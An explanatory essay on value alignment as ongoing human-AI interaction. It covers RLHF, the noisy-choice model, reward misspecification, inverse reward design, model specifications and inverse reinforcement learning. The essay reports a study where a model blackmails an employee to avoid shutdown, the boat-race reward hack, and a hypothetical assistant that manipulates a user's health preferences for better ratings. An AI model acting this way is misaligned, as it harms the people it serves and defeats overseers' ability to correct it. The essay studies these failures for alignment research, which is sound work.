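# Value alignment as human-AI interaction: learning and tracking what people want over time

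## What it means to treat value alignment as an interaction

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want, in keeping with what they care about. Much of the practical work happens before a system reaches its users. Developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers and train the model towards the answers people preferred. A second line of research treats alignment as something that happens during use. Over many turns, the system learns more about what a person wants, and the person learns what the system is good for. The two approaches differ most when one system works for one person over months, because that person may be unsure what they want at first and may want something else later.

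### Preferences, values and rewards

A preference is a person's ranking of options or outcomes at a given time. Someone who would rather have a salad than a burger for lunch today prefers the salad, whatever their reason and whatever they would choose tomorrow. A value, such as health or honesty, is a more lasting and general standard by which a person judges options. People can also judge their own preferences by their values. For example, someone who values their health may want the burger but wish they didn't.

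*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one thing is better than another. Health and beauty are "thick" concepts because they describe a thing as well as praise it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides what people want and value into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's sense of who they are, and abstract values. These layers can conflict at the same time, as when someone on a diet craves fast food.

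Researchers represent a person's preferences with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, because computers handle numbers more easily than rankings. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in any situation, or how likely it is to take each action. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Researchers in that field also use "value" to mean an estimate of future reward, and Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that papers often use both this sense and the moral one without distinguishing them. In "value alignment", the word has its moral sense.

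### From choices to numbers

Nobody can read a reward function directly off a person. Researchers can observe choices, but people choose inconsistently. The same person picks the salad on most days and the burger on some, with no change of heart in between. The usual way to handle this is the noisy-choice model (also known as Boltzmann rationality), which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. For two options A and B:

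P(A over B) = exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, exp is the exponential function, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose the salad has a reward of 2, the burger a reward of 1, and β is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the chance of salad is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. This person always prefers salad but still eats a burger at roughly one lunch in four. With β at 0 they would pick each option half the time, and with β at 3 they would pick the salad 95% of the time. With β at 1, rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the difference between the rewards matters.

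To learn a preference, a machine reverses this calculation and finds the rewards that make the person's choices most likely. A large difference in reward and a high β have the same effect on choices, so engineers commonly set β to 1 and include its effect in the scale of the rewards.

The formula models errors as random, but people also err in systematic ways, for instance by favouring whichever option is worded more appealingly. It also doesn't allow for a change of mind. Because r is fixed, every burger counts as a mistake, so someone who no longer likes salad looks at first like someone who is choosing carelessly.

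### Learning from human feedback

The best-known use of the noisy-choice model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards responses that people, or a model of people's ratings, judge better. Lambert sets it out in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model until it can follow instructions.
2. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices.
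3. The language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher.

The second step uses the formula to train the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. For each comparison, the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average penalty across all the comparisons.

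Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, fitted rewards in this way to judgments of pairs of short video clips. A rater could choose one clip, mark the two as equally good, or mark them as incomparable. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a constant chance of error, because raters sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

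RLHF is attractive because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one or explain what makes it good. It is now one of several stages in training a language model. Lambert places it beside instruction training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and says it handles qualities of style and taste that are hard to quantify. The people who compare answers are often paid annotators, whose judgments the developers pool. Some products also ask their users to pick between two answers, but even then developers usually use the choice to train a general model, not to learn what that particular user wants.

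### People as a source of labels

In this procedure, a person sees two answers, clicks on one and has no further role. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) object in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that this reduces the human to a source of preference labels. The labels are a sound target only if three things are true.

Learning from comparisons assumes that the annotator has a preference to record. An annotator with no view must still click on something, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many clicks record no settled preference. They accept that the assumption is reasonable when one answer is plainly better, but it is less secure for contested judgments, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. The 2017 experiment did let its raters decline a comparison, but it excluded those comparisons from the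 data, so the reward model never had to represent a pair that a person could not rank.

The preference also has to stay the same, at least from the click until the trained model is in use. Developers usually collect feedback straight after an answer appears. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user has not yet acted on the answer at that moment. For example, a traveller rates an itinerary before taking the trip. If the traveller lowers the rating afterwards, their tastes may have changed, or they may only have learned something about the hotels. Either way, the first rating no longer reflects their opinion.

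Finally, the system must not affect the preference it serves. The standard calculation contains a reward function and a policy, but it does not represent how the policy's actions can change a person's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that leaving this out can reward a system for changing people in ways they may not want.

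RLHF is still useful. For a single question with a clearly better answer, all three assumptions are close enough to true. They become less accurate as the questions get more personal and the interactions get longer.

### Taking turns

The interactive view puts the person back into the calculation. In the usual setup, as Chen and colleagues write it, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r(x, y), where x is a prompt and y an answer. They propose to maximise a sum over a whole series of turns instead:

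r(x₁, h₁, a₁) + r(x₂, h₂, a₂; history) + r(x₃, h₃, a₃; history) + …

At each turn, x is the situation, h is what the human does, a is what the AI does, and the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. An answer that pleases the user now can therefore lower the total reward if it leads to worse turns later. For example, a developer relies on a coding assistant's suggestions until a few turn out to be wrong, then starts asking for explanations and checking the code, and relaxes again once the assistant proves reliable. An assistant that flags its own uncertainty may please the developer less at that moment but still help them produce better code.

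The formula is best read as a statement of what one would want to optimise, because it is far from complete as a method. Nobody has a reward function for whole working relationships. When Chen and colleagues surveyed 70 researchers at a workshop on the subject, the barrier participants named most often was a lack of theory about how people and AI systems interact.

Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, go further and define alignment as a continuing process in which people and systems build, maintain and repair a shared understanding, and people come to rely on the system about as much as they should. Their position paper uses illustrations rather than experiments. In one useful example, a user in New York asks an agent for an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference near Washington. The agent suggests that this means a flight from LaGuardia that costs under $400 and leaves between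 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The user replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100.

The user may well have had no such rule until the agent's proposal prompted one. Suppose the agent then saves the rule and applies it to later trips. The user keeps accepting the results because accepting is easy, even after they come to care more about a short ride to the airport than about the money. After several good bookings, they also stop reading the full itinerary and check only the summary. All three assumptions are now in doubt, although the agent has done nothing that looks like misbehaviour.

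### From hidden goals to months of conversation

Researchers modeled assistance as turn-taking before RLHF was applied to language models. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) described hidden-goal decision problems. At the start of an episode, the user picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find on a computer. The assistant can see the state of the world and every action the user takes, but not the goal. The two take turns acting, and the assistant may always pass. In the folder example, the assistant's estimate of the destination improves as the user clicks through directories, and at some point it offers a shortcut. Assistants built this way substantially reduced the user's effort in two game-like environments and a folder-navigation task.

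The user in that model acts on a goal without trying to communicate it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues made the human a full participant. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from someone's behaviour, and in its classic form the machine watches an expert who acts as if alone. They objected that brewing coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it about coffee. A person who wants help later will explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are, and the robot should be able to ask what a button does. They formalised this interaction as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function at the start. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement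 Learning* (2018), the person has a reason to make the intended recipe clear, and the robot can start helping before it is sure which recipe it is.

Both models are interactive, but they assume that what the person wants stays fixed. The goal in the 2014 model is constant throughout an episode, and the reward function in the 2016 game never changes and is perfectly known to the human. This is a fair assumption for finding a folder or making dinner, but a much stronger one for an assistant that talks with the same user for months.

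*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models follow one user's preferences through long histories. Performance fell as the history grew and as users expressed their preferences less directly. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) adds preferences that change over time. In its opening example, a user enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct frameworks, but never mentions the change. An assistant that answers her next question in the Socratic style has correctly remembered what she told it but missed that her preference has changed.

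### Alice's request

Carroll and colleagues describe a case that is no easier even though the user announces the switch. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

An assistant can learn, track, or shape what Alice prefers. It learns a preference by estimating it from what she says and does, and tracks it by updating that estimate as she changes. It shapes a preference when it leads her to want something she would not have wanted had the assistant done nothing. A single message may do more than one of these at once. If the assistant asks Alice whether she is sure about the burger, it gathers evidence about her preference and may also make her less sure.

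Learning what Alice wants looks simple here, because she said it. Tracking it is harder, because she could type the same second request for different reasons. She might be acting on a moment of hunger, of the kind she foresaw when she gave the first instruction. Her doctor might have told her that the problem has cleared up, in which case she values her health as much as ever but has new information about burgers. Or she might have decided that she would rather enjoy her meals than stick to a diet.

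A second version of the story illustrates shaping. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes them. In the end Alice eats fast food routinely, feels no guilt, and approves of how the assistant has treated her. She would give it excellent ratings, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

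Even if the assistant knew exactly what Alice wanted when she gave the instruction, what she wants now, and how much of the change it had caused, it would still have to decide which of her preferences to follow. If it refuses to place the order, it follows the instruction she gave for this situation but overrides her current request. Placing the order would respect what she wants now, but it would discard an instruction meant to hold against requests like this one.

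## Why values cannot be fully written down in advance

Alice's first instruction was a specification, meaning a statement of what a system should do, written before it acts. She didn't say what counts as unhealthy, whether birthdays are an exception, or whether the instruction should still apply if her doctor gives her the all-clear. She could have written more, but even with great care she couldn't have covered everything, and the assistant would still have had to guess in some cases.

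AI developers face the same temptation, and they usually write down a goal rather than the behaviour that would achieve it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, traces this habit to the difficulty of programming behaviour directly. Hardly anyone can write a program that steers a robot through a cluttered room, but it is fairly easy to reward the robot for reaching the far side and let an optimisation algorithm work out the steps. The designer then finds out what they asked for only when they see the result. Better algorithms don't help, because a more capable system is better at exploiting any gap between the stated goal and the intended one, and people are more likely to give it important work.

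### Four ways to fall short

Nobody foresees every case that a written objective will have to cover. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. The developers didn't anticipate that it could score highly by spinning in circles around the targets and never finishing the race.

Even the cases people foresee take time to write down. Alice could list every food and every occasion, but she would soon be doing more work than the assistant saves her. For a language model, the full list is impossible to write. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that a complete specification would need the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and answer.

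Users also misjudge how the system will act. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes someone who asks a household robot for a cup of tea, expecting it to climb a ladder to the cupboard and take the good leaves. But the robot can't climb ladders, so it uses poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard, which still satisfies the request. The paper defines a stated goal as misaligned if the robot can achieve it without achieving the user's full goal. Whether an instruction is adequate therefore depends on what the robot can do. If the good leaves had been the only ones within its reach, "make tea" would have been adequate.

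Asking the user "is that all you want?" wouldn't help, because they would say yes. Mechergui and Sreedharan learn more by starting from the plan the user had in mind. If the robot knows that plan and what the user believes about the robot, it can work out the result the user expected: tea made, good leaves used, ladder standing by the cupboard. That result includes everything the user wants, along with things they don't care about. The robot can then ask about the items the user didn't mention and learn that the leaves matter and the ladder doesn't.

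Finally, people may not know what they want until they see it. In mild cases, they can recognise a good result but couldn't have described it beforehand. More seriously, the traveller may not have had the JFK rule at all until the agent prompted it. If so, a longer booking form could not have captured the rule, though it would help a user who had simply forgotten to mention one.

### The analogy with contracts

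Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts. A complete contingent contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every state of the world, and people almost never manage to write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Its terms omit exceptions that both parties intend, such as no delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop and no payment if the peas are rotten.

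Reward functions have gaps for the same reasons contracts do. Drafters can't think of everything, and at some point more drafting isn't worth the effort. They also have to leave out terms they can't use, such as those that depend on facts a court has no way to verify or on things engineers don't know how to make a machine learn. Some gaps are deliberate. Parties to a contract who expect to know more later may leave terms open and renegotiate, and designers may release a system with a plan to revise its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for it.

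Economics also suggests that when some goals are hard to reward reliably, it may be better to weaken the rewards for the others. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, the designers of a self-driving car can reward speed precisely but can reward consideration for other drivers only unreliably, so it may be best to reward speed less strongly than they could.

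The analogy is weaker for motives. An employee has their own interests, so the contract has to give them a reason to do the job. A machine gets its goal from its designer, so in principle their goals should match. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this difference is smaller than it looks, because a conflict of interest arises whenever a system pursues a reward that differs from what the designer wants, even if nobody intended it.

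Human workers also meet obligations that their contracts don't spell out. Suppose a contract pays someone for each box they carry across a room, and a vase appears in their path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it. They know that their employer might charge them for the damage or fire them, and they would feel bad about breaking the vase anyway. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. A reward function has no implied terms, so a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes will ignore the vase.

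A rule against breaking things wouldn't fix this. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the worker should break the vase, unless perhaps the patients hold it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines to learn to predict what a community would judge wrong in the circumstances. They distinguish learning these norms, which belong to a group, from learning an individual's preferences. A mover can infer from implied terms that he shouldn't break the customer's vase, but not which room the customer would like it in.

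### What happens to whatever is left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that a system given a specification covering most of what people care about can still leave them worse off than if it had done nothing.

In one model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one means less of another. The written objective mentions only some of the attributes, and the system keeps raising its score on those.

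Suppose there are 100 units to share among four goods, and the true value of an allocation is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts. Each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The written objective adds the square roots of only the first two amounts.

| Allocation | Written objective | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (16, 16, 34, 34) | 8.0 | 19.7 |
| (25, 25, 25, 25) | 10.0 | 20.0 |
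| (34, 34, 16, 16) | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| (50, 50, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's first transfers help the person. Adding a unit to a good that has 16 units raises its value by about 0.125, while taking a unit from a good that has 34 lowers its value by only about 0.086. At 25 units each, the gain and the loss are equal. After that, every transfer does net harm, and by the third row the person is only as well off as at the start. The system continues to the last row because its score is still rising, so anyone watching only the score would see steady progress.

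The loss in this example has a limit because no good can fall below zero. The theorem covers worse cases. It says that optimising any fixed objective that omits an attribute will eventually push the true value below any level one cares to name, given two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of value, the set of feasible states at or above that level must be compact, which here means closed and bounded.
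- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to do that much damage.

If the example used logarithms instead of square roots, the true value would fall without limit as the last two goods ran out, because the logarithm of a number close to zero is a very large negative number.

The model assumes a system that optimises relentlessly and an objective that never changes, and it applies only to attributes that compete for the same resources. A recommender system fits these restrictions reasonably well. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They put only the first two in the objective because those are easier to measure. Overall value rises for a while and then falls, and the same eventually happens if they choose any other pair.

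Listing everything people value isn't enough either, because each item also needs the right weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses objectives that give a small reward for reaching an intermediate step as well as a large one for reaching the real goal. In its main example, the best policy under such an objective is to stay at the intermediate step forever. Similarly, a system told to save for someone's holiday, and given a little credit for money in the bank, could keep saving and never book the trip.

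Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the system to leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it. In the example of the four goods, it could then only move units between the first two, which already have equal shares, so it would do nothing. This is safe but not very useful, and in practice it is hard to tell a system to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down.

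The other remedy is for the person to revise the objective as they go. At the start they name the first two goods, where an extra unit adds the most value, and they stop the system when all four reach 25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this supervision improves the true value at each step, as long as the objective names the goods where an extra unit currently adds the most value, the system doesn't waste resources, and it doesn't move too far between check-ins. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The person must also notice when the goods they left out are running low, which the traveller who had stopped reading the full itinerary would have missed.

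### Reading a specification as evidence

A system could also do some of this work itself by treating the written objective as evidence of what its designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer doesn't anticipate that the robot might encounter lava, so the reward function contains no penalty for it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

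Inverse reward design means working out the true reward from the written one and the environment the designer had in mind. It starts with an assumption about how designers write rewards:

P(written | true, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here M is the environment the designer was thinking of, and V is the amount of true reward the robot would be expected to collect in M if it followed the written reward. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the noisy-choice model again, except that the designer is choosing between reward functions and not between lunches. As before, β measures how reliably they choose well. The robot then applies Bayes' rule:

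P(true | written, M) ∝ P(written | true, M) × P(true)

P(true) is the probability the robot gave each possible true reward before it saw the written one. The engineer's environment contains no lava, so the robot's behaviour there earns the same amount whether lava is harmless or deadly. The written reward is therefore equally likely either way, so the robot should be just as unsure about lava as before. It does learn something about grass, because an engineer who liked grass would probably not have written a penalty for it.

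A robot that is unsure about the reward may still cross the lava. Suppose a detour is worth 0 points, and there is a 10% chance that crossing loses 10 points and a 90% chance that it is a harmless shortcut worth 2. Crossing is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 points on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards, so it takes the detour to avoid a possible loss of 10. In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw only raw sensor readings. It did less well when a classifier first sorted everything it saw into the terrain types the designer knew about.

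The same caution keeps the robot away from unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The robot also cannot be expected to recover a true reward that is nothing like the ones it considered possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key.

The idea helps interpret Alice's instruction. She wrote it when she was ill, and she would probably have used the same words whether or not she wanted it to lapse once she recovered. If she now says her doctor has cleared her, the assistant is in the same position as the robot at the edge of the lava. It can infer almost nothing about this case from the instruction, so it should ask. If she only says she is hungry, it can infer a great deal, because hunger is the case she had in mind. However, the method infers one fixed reward from the words, so it can't represent the possibility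 that Alice meant what she wrote and has since decided she would rather enjoy her meals.

### Constitutions and model specs

The companies behind the leading chatbots now write much of their specification in ordinary prose. Anthropic's current document is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The first version, published in 2023, consisted of instructions for avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), Claude models struggled to apply those instructions to new situations. The new version explains the reasons for its guidance at length, though it also includes some absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the document in training to create data and rank answers.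 Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the model's answers may still fall short of the document.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company describes as a living document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false premises, removed advice meant for older models, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Contract theorists would call this kind of regular revision planned renegotiation.

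A model's written specification has to serve every user, so it can set out how the model should treat people's requests but not what a particular person wants. Its principles can also conflict with each other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 400,000 requests that each force a trade-off between two reasonable values. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Zhang and colleagues gave the requests to twelve models and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

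They then had three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judge whether answers from five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec of the time. OpenAI's judge, o3, was also one of the five models tested. All five models failed on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where their answers strongly disagreed. If five quite different answers all fail, it may be that no answer would have passed, and when the researchers read such cases they found principles that contradicted each other or had no clear meaning. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the same wording differently.

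The requests were designed to cause conflict, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use, and OpenAI has since revised the document. The general problem will be harder to remove. *Mind the Gap* (2026) observes that when a specification is silent or contradictory, annotators and training algorithms have substantial discretion over which answer ranks higher. Not every gap is a fault, though. Zhang and colleagues also found requests to which the models gave very different answers that all complied with the specification. They count this as a lack of detail, but it also lets a model follow the user's preferences.

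A specification would need less detail if models could apply its principles to cases it doesn't mention. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one scenario, a model in a fictional workplace can try to avoid being shut down by threatening to expose an employee's affair. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The constitution doesn't directly mention such situations, and the stories weren't aimed at them.

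When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations similar to those in three tests, its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised users on their ethical dilemmas worked at least as well and carried over better to a broader audit.

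This is encouraging for specification writers because it suggests that explaining a principle can cover cases they never thought of. The evidence comes mostly from small and mid-sized models and a limited set of tests. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to behave better, so they had probably done more than memorise it. But they still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The tests also concerned ethical conduct in general, not whether a model got better at serving one person over time.

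### Do language models already know what people value?

A fair objection is that many of these examples involve an older kind of machine. The boat and the box-carrying robot had no information about the world beyond their rewards. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about vases, tea and lava, and people can give it a short request and rely on its common sense. If models already understand human values, perhaps there is little left to specify.

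The objection is right about the vase, because a model can pick up implied terms from text, which makes specifications much easier to write. But knowing what people commonly value doesn't settle what to do when those values conflict. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested were presumably all trained on text about the same values, yet they ranked them differently. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

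A model can also contain knowledge of a value and fail to act on it. Kutasov and colleagues quote the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail. The reasoning described using an affair as leverage as something that "could be considered blackmail" and as an ethical grey area, then justified going ahead because the stakes were high. More knowledge of human values would not have changed much here. Changing what such models did took further training.

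Even a model that captured common values perfectly and always acted on them could not infer from them what Alice wants for dinner. Most people value both their health and their pleasures, so the assistant can make a sensible first guess, but it would make the same guess for everyone who typed the same request. Similarly, the assistant to the chief executive in HorizonBench may have learned that busy executives often want direct answers, but not that she now wants them. It could not have learned her preference from general text, and if it changed after the model was trained, the training data could not have included the change. The assistant has to learn it from her, by asking or by observing what she does.

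## Inferring preferences from what people do

Preference inference means estimating a person's preferences from their behavior. An assistant that sees Alice order burgers week after week can conclude that she likes them without asking her. It can also learn preferences she would never think to put in an instruction.

The best-developed version is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), suggested using it to teach machines skills by example and to find out what a natural system is optimising. These uses have different standards of success. Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a machine copying an expert can use a reward function the expert never had, as long as it leads to the right behaviour.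 But an assistant that is supposed to serve Alice needs to find the reward function she actually has.

Every method also needs a behavioural model, a rule for what a person with given preferences would do. Ng and Russell assumed that people act optimally. Many later methods use the noisy-choice model. When one choice leads to others, these methods replace an option's reward with the total reward the person can expect from choosing it.

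### What one burger reveals

Suppose the assistant starts with two equally likely hypotheses: Alice cares most about her health, or she cares most about convenience. Under either hypothesis, the meal she favours has a reward of 2, the other meal has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The noisy-choice model then gives her an 88% chance of picking the favoured meal, because exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1) is 0.88.

Alice orders a burger. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance it gave to a burger, then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

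P(convenience | burger) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

After one burger, the probability that the person favours convenience has risen from 50% to 88%. A second burger would raise it to 98%, while a salad would bring it back to 50%.

A third hypothesis is that Alice cares most about her health but acts on impulse at lunch, so she still picks the burger 88% of the time. If all three hypotheses start at one third, seeing her choose one burger leaves convenience and impulse at 47% each, and health without the impulse at 6%. Seeing more burgers will all but eliminate health without the impulse, but it will never help the assistant tell the other two apart. Both hypotheses give the burger the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same number each time, and the ratio between them stays at its starting value.

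The two remaining hypotheses call for opposite kinds of help. If Alice wants convenience, the assistant should have the burger order ready by noon. If she is giving in to an impulse, the assistant might do better to suggest a salad at ten, before she gets hungry.

### Ambiguity with the right behavioural model

Some ambiguity about Alice's rewards remains even if the assistant knows exactly how her choices depend on them and can watch her forever. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They prove that, for a noisy chooser, there are two ways to change the reward function without changing behaviour.

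Potential shaping adds a bonus when a person enters a situation and takes it back when the person leaves. If Alice gains a point whenever she walks into the burger bar and loses it whenever she walks out, the two cancel and no plan becomes more attractive than before.

The other involves chance. Suppose half of all delivered burgers arrive hot and half arrive cold. Alice's orders depend only on the average reward of ordering, which is 2 whether she gets 4 from a hot burger and 0 from a cold one, or the reverse. Few people prefer cold burgers, but her orders alone don't show whether she does.

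Neither ambiguity matters while circumstances stay the same. But if a new courier delivers every burger hot, one of these reward functions makes an order worth 4 and the other makes it worth nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action has different effects in a new environment, the inferred reward could give that action any value there. This result requires rewards that depend on how an action turns out, as they do with burgers. An assistant that works for someone for months will encounter many changes like the new courier.

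Someone who always picks the better option is harder to learn from than someone who sometimes errs, because perfect choices show which option is better but not by how much. When choices are noisy, an observer can use the noisy-choice model to infer the size of the gap from how often the person picks each option. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference relies on unlimited data and on noise of exactly the assumed form.

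### Why simplicity doesn't help

In practice, nobody knows exactly how a person's choices depend on their preferences, and more data may not help. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrates this with the "easy goal inference problem", which is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers the problem wide open.

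The table already predicts everything Alice does, so it can't be improved in the usual way, by making its predictions more accurate. An assistant that copied Alice perfectly would order the same burgers she does. To do better than her, it has to know which of her choices were mistakes, and the table doesn't label them. Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

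A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation of the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this fails. They call the rule that turns a person's rewards into behaviour a planner. It includes all the person's biases as well as their good sense. The observer knows everything Alice would do and tries to split it into a planner and a reward function. The argument goes as follows:

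1. Any reward function fits her behaviour if one picks the right planner. For example, a planner could ignore the rewards completely and just do whatever Alice does.
2. To narrow things down, the observer looks for the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can write out.
3. No pair can be much simpler than Alice's behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function produces that behaviour.
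4. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than her behaviour. In one, every reward is zero and the planner ignores rewards, so Alice wants nothing. In another, whatever she does has a reward of 1 and everything else 0, so she never makes a mistake. These pairs are therefore among the simplest available.
5. Any pair also has a mirror image that reverses both the rewards and the planner. If one pair describes Alice as valuing health and pursuing it clumsily, its mirror image describes her as hating health and being very bad at avoiding it. The two are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

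The proof assumes a programming language in which short programs can carry out basic steps such as reversing a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones. Part of their argument is that a sensible account would have to state the strength of every bias. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the mirror image alone leaves the assistant unable to tell whether to help Alice eat well or stop her.

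This also limits an older use of simplicity to choose between reward functions. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell broke ties by favouring functions that are non-zero in only a few states. That is sensible when the planner is fixed, but if the planner is also unknown, the simplest reward function is zero everywhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how opposite rewards can explain the same action. A player has a full house, and her opponent Bob is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, which favour her, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. An onlooker could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but would still be relying on assumptions about what poker players usually want.

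Armstrong and Mindermann call such ideas normative assumptions. They are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and we can't get them from observing behaviour. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out inferring preferences, as long as somebody provides the assumptions.

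People don't always agree on whether an action reflects a bias or a preference. In the interview *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), the researcher Owain Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute party. Reasonable friends might disagree about whether this is a bias or the person values living for the moment.

### Building in a known bias

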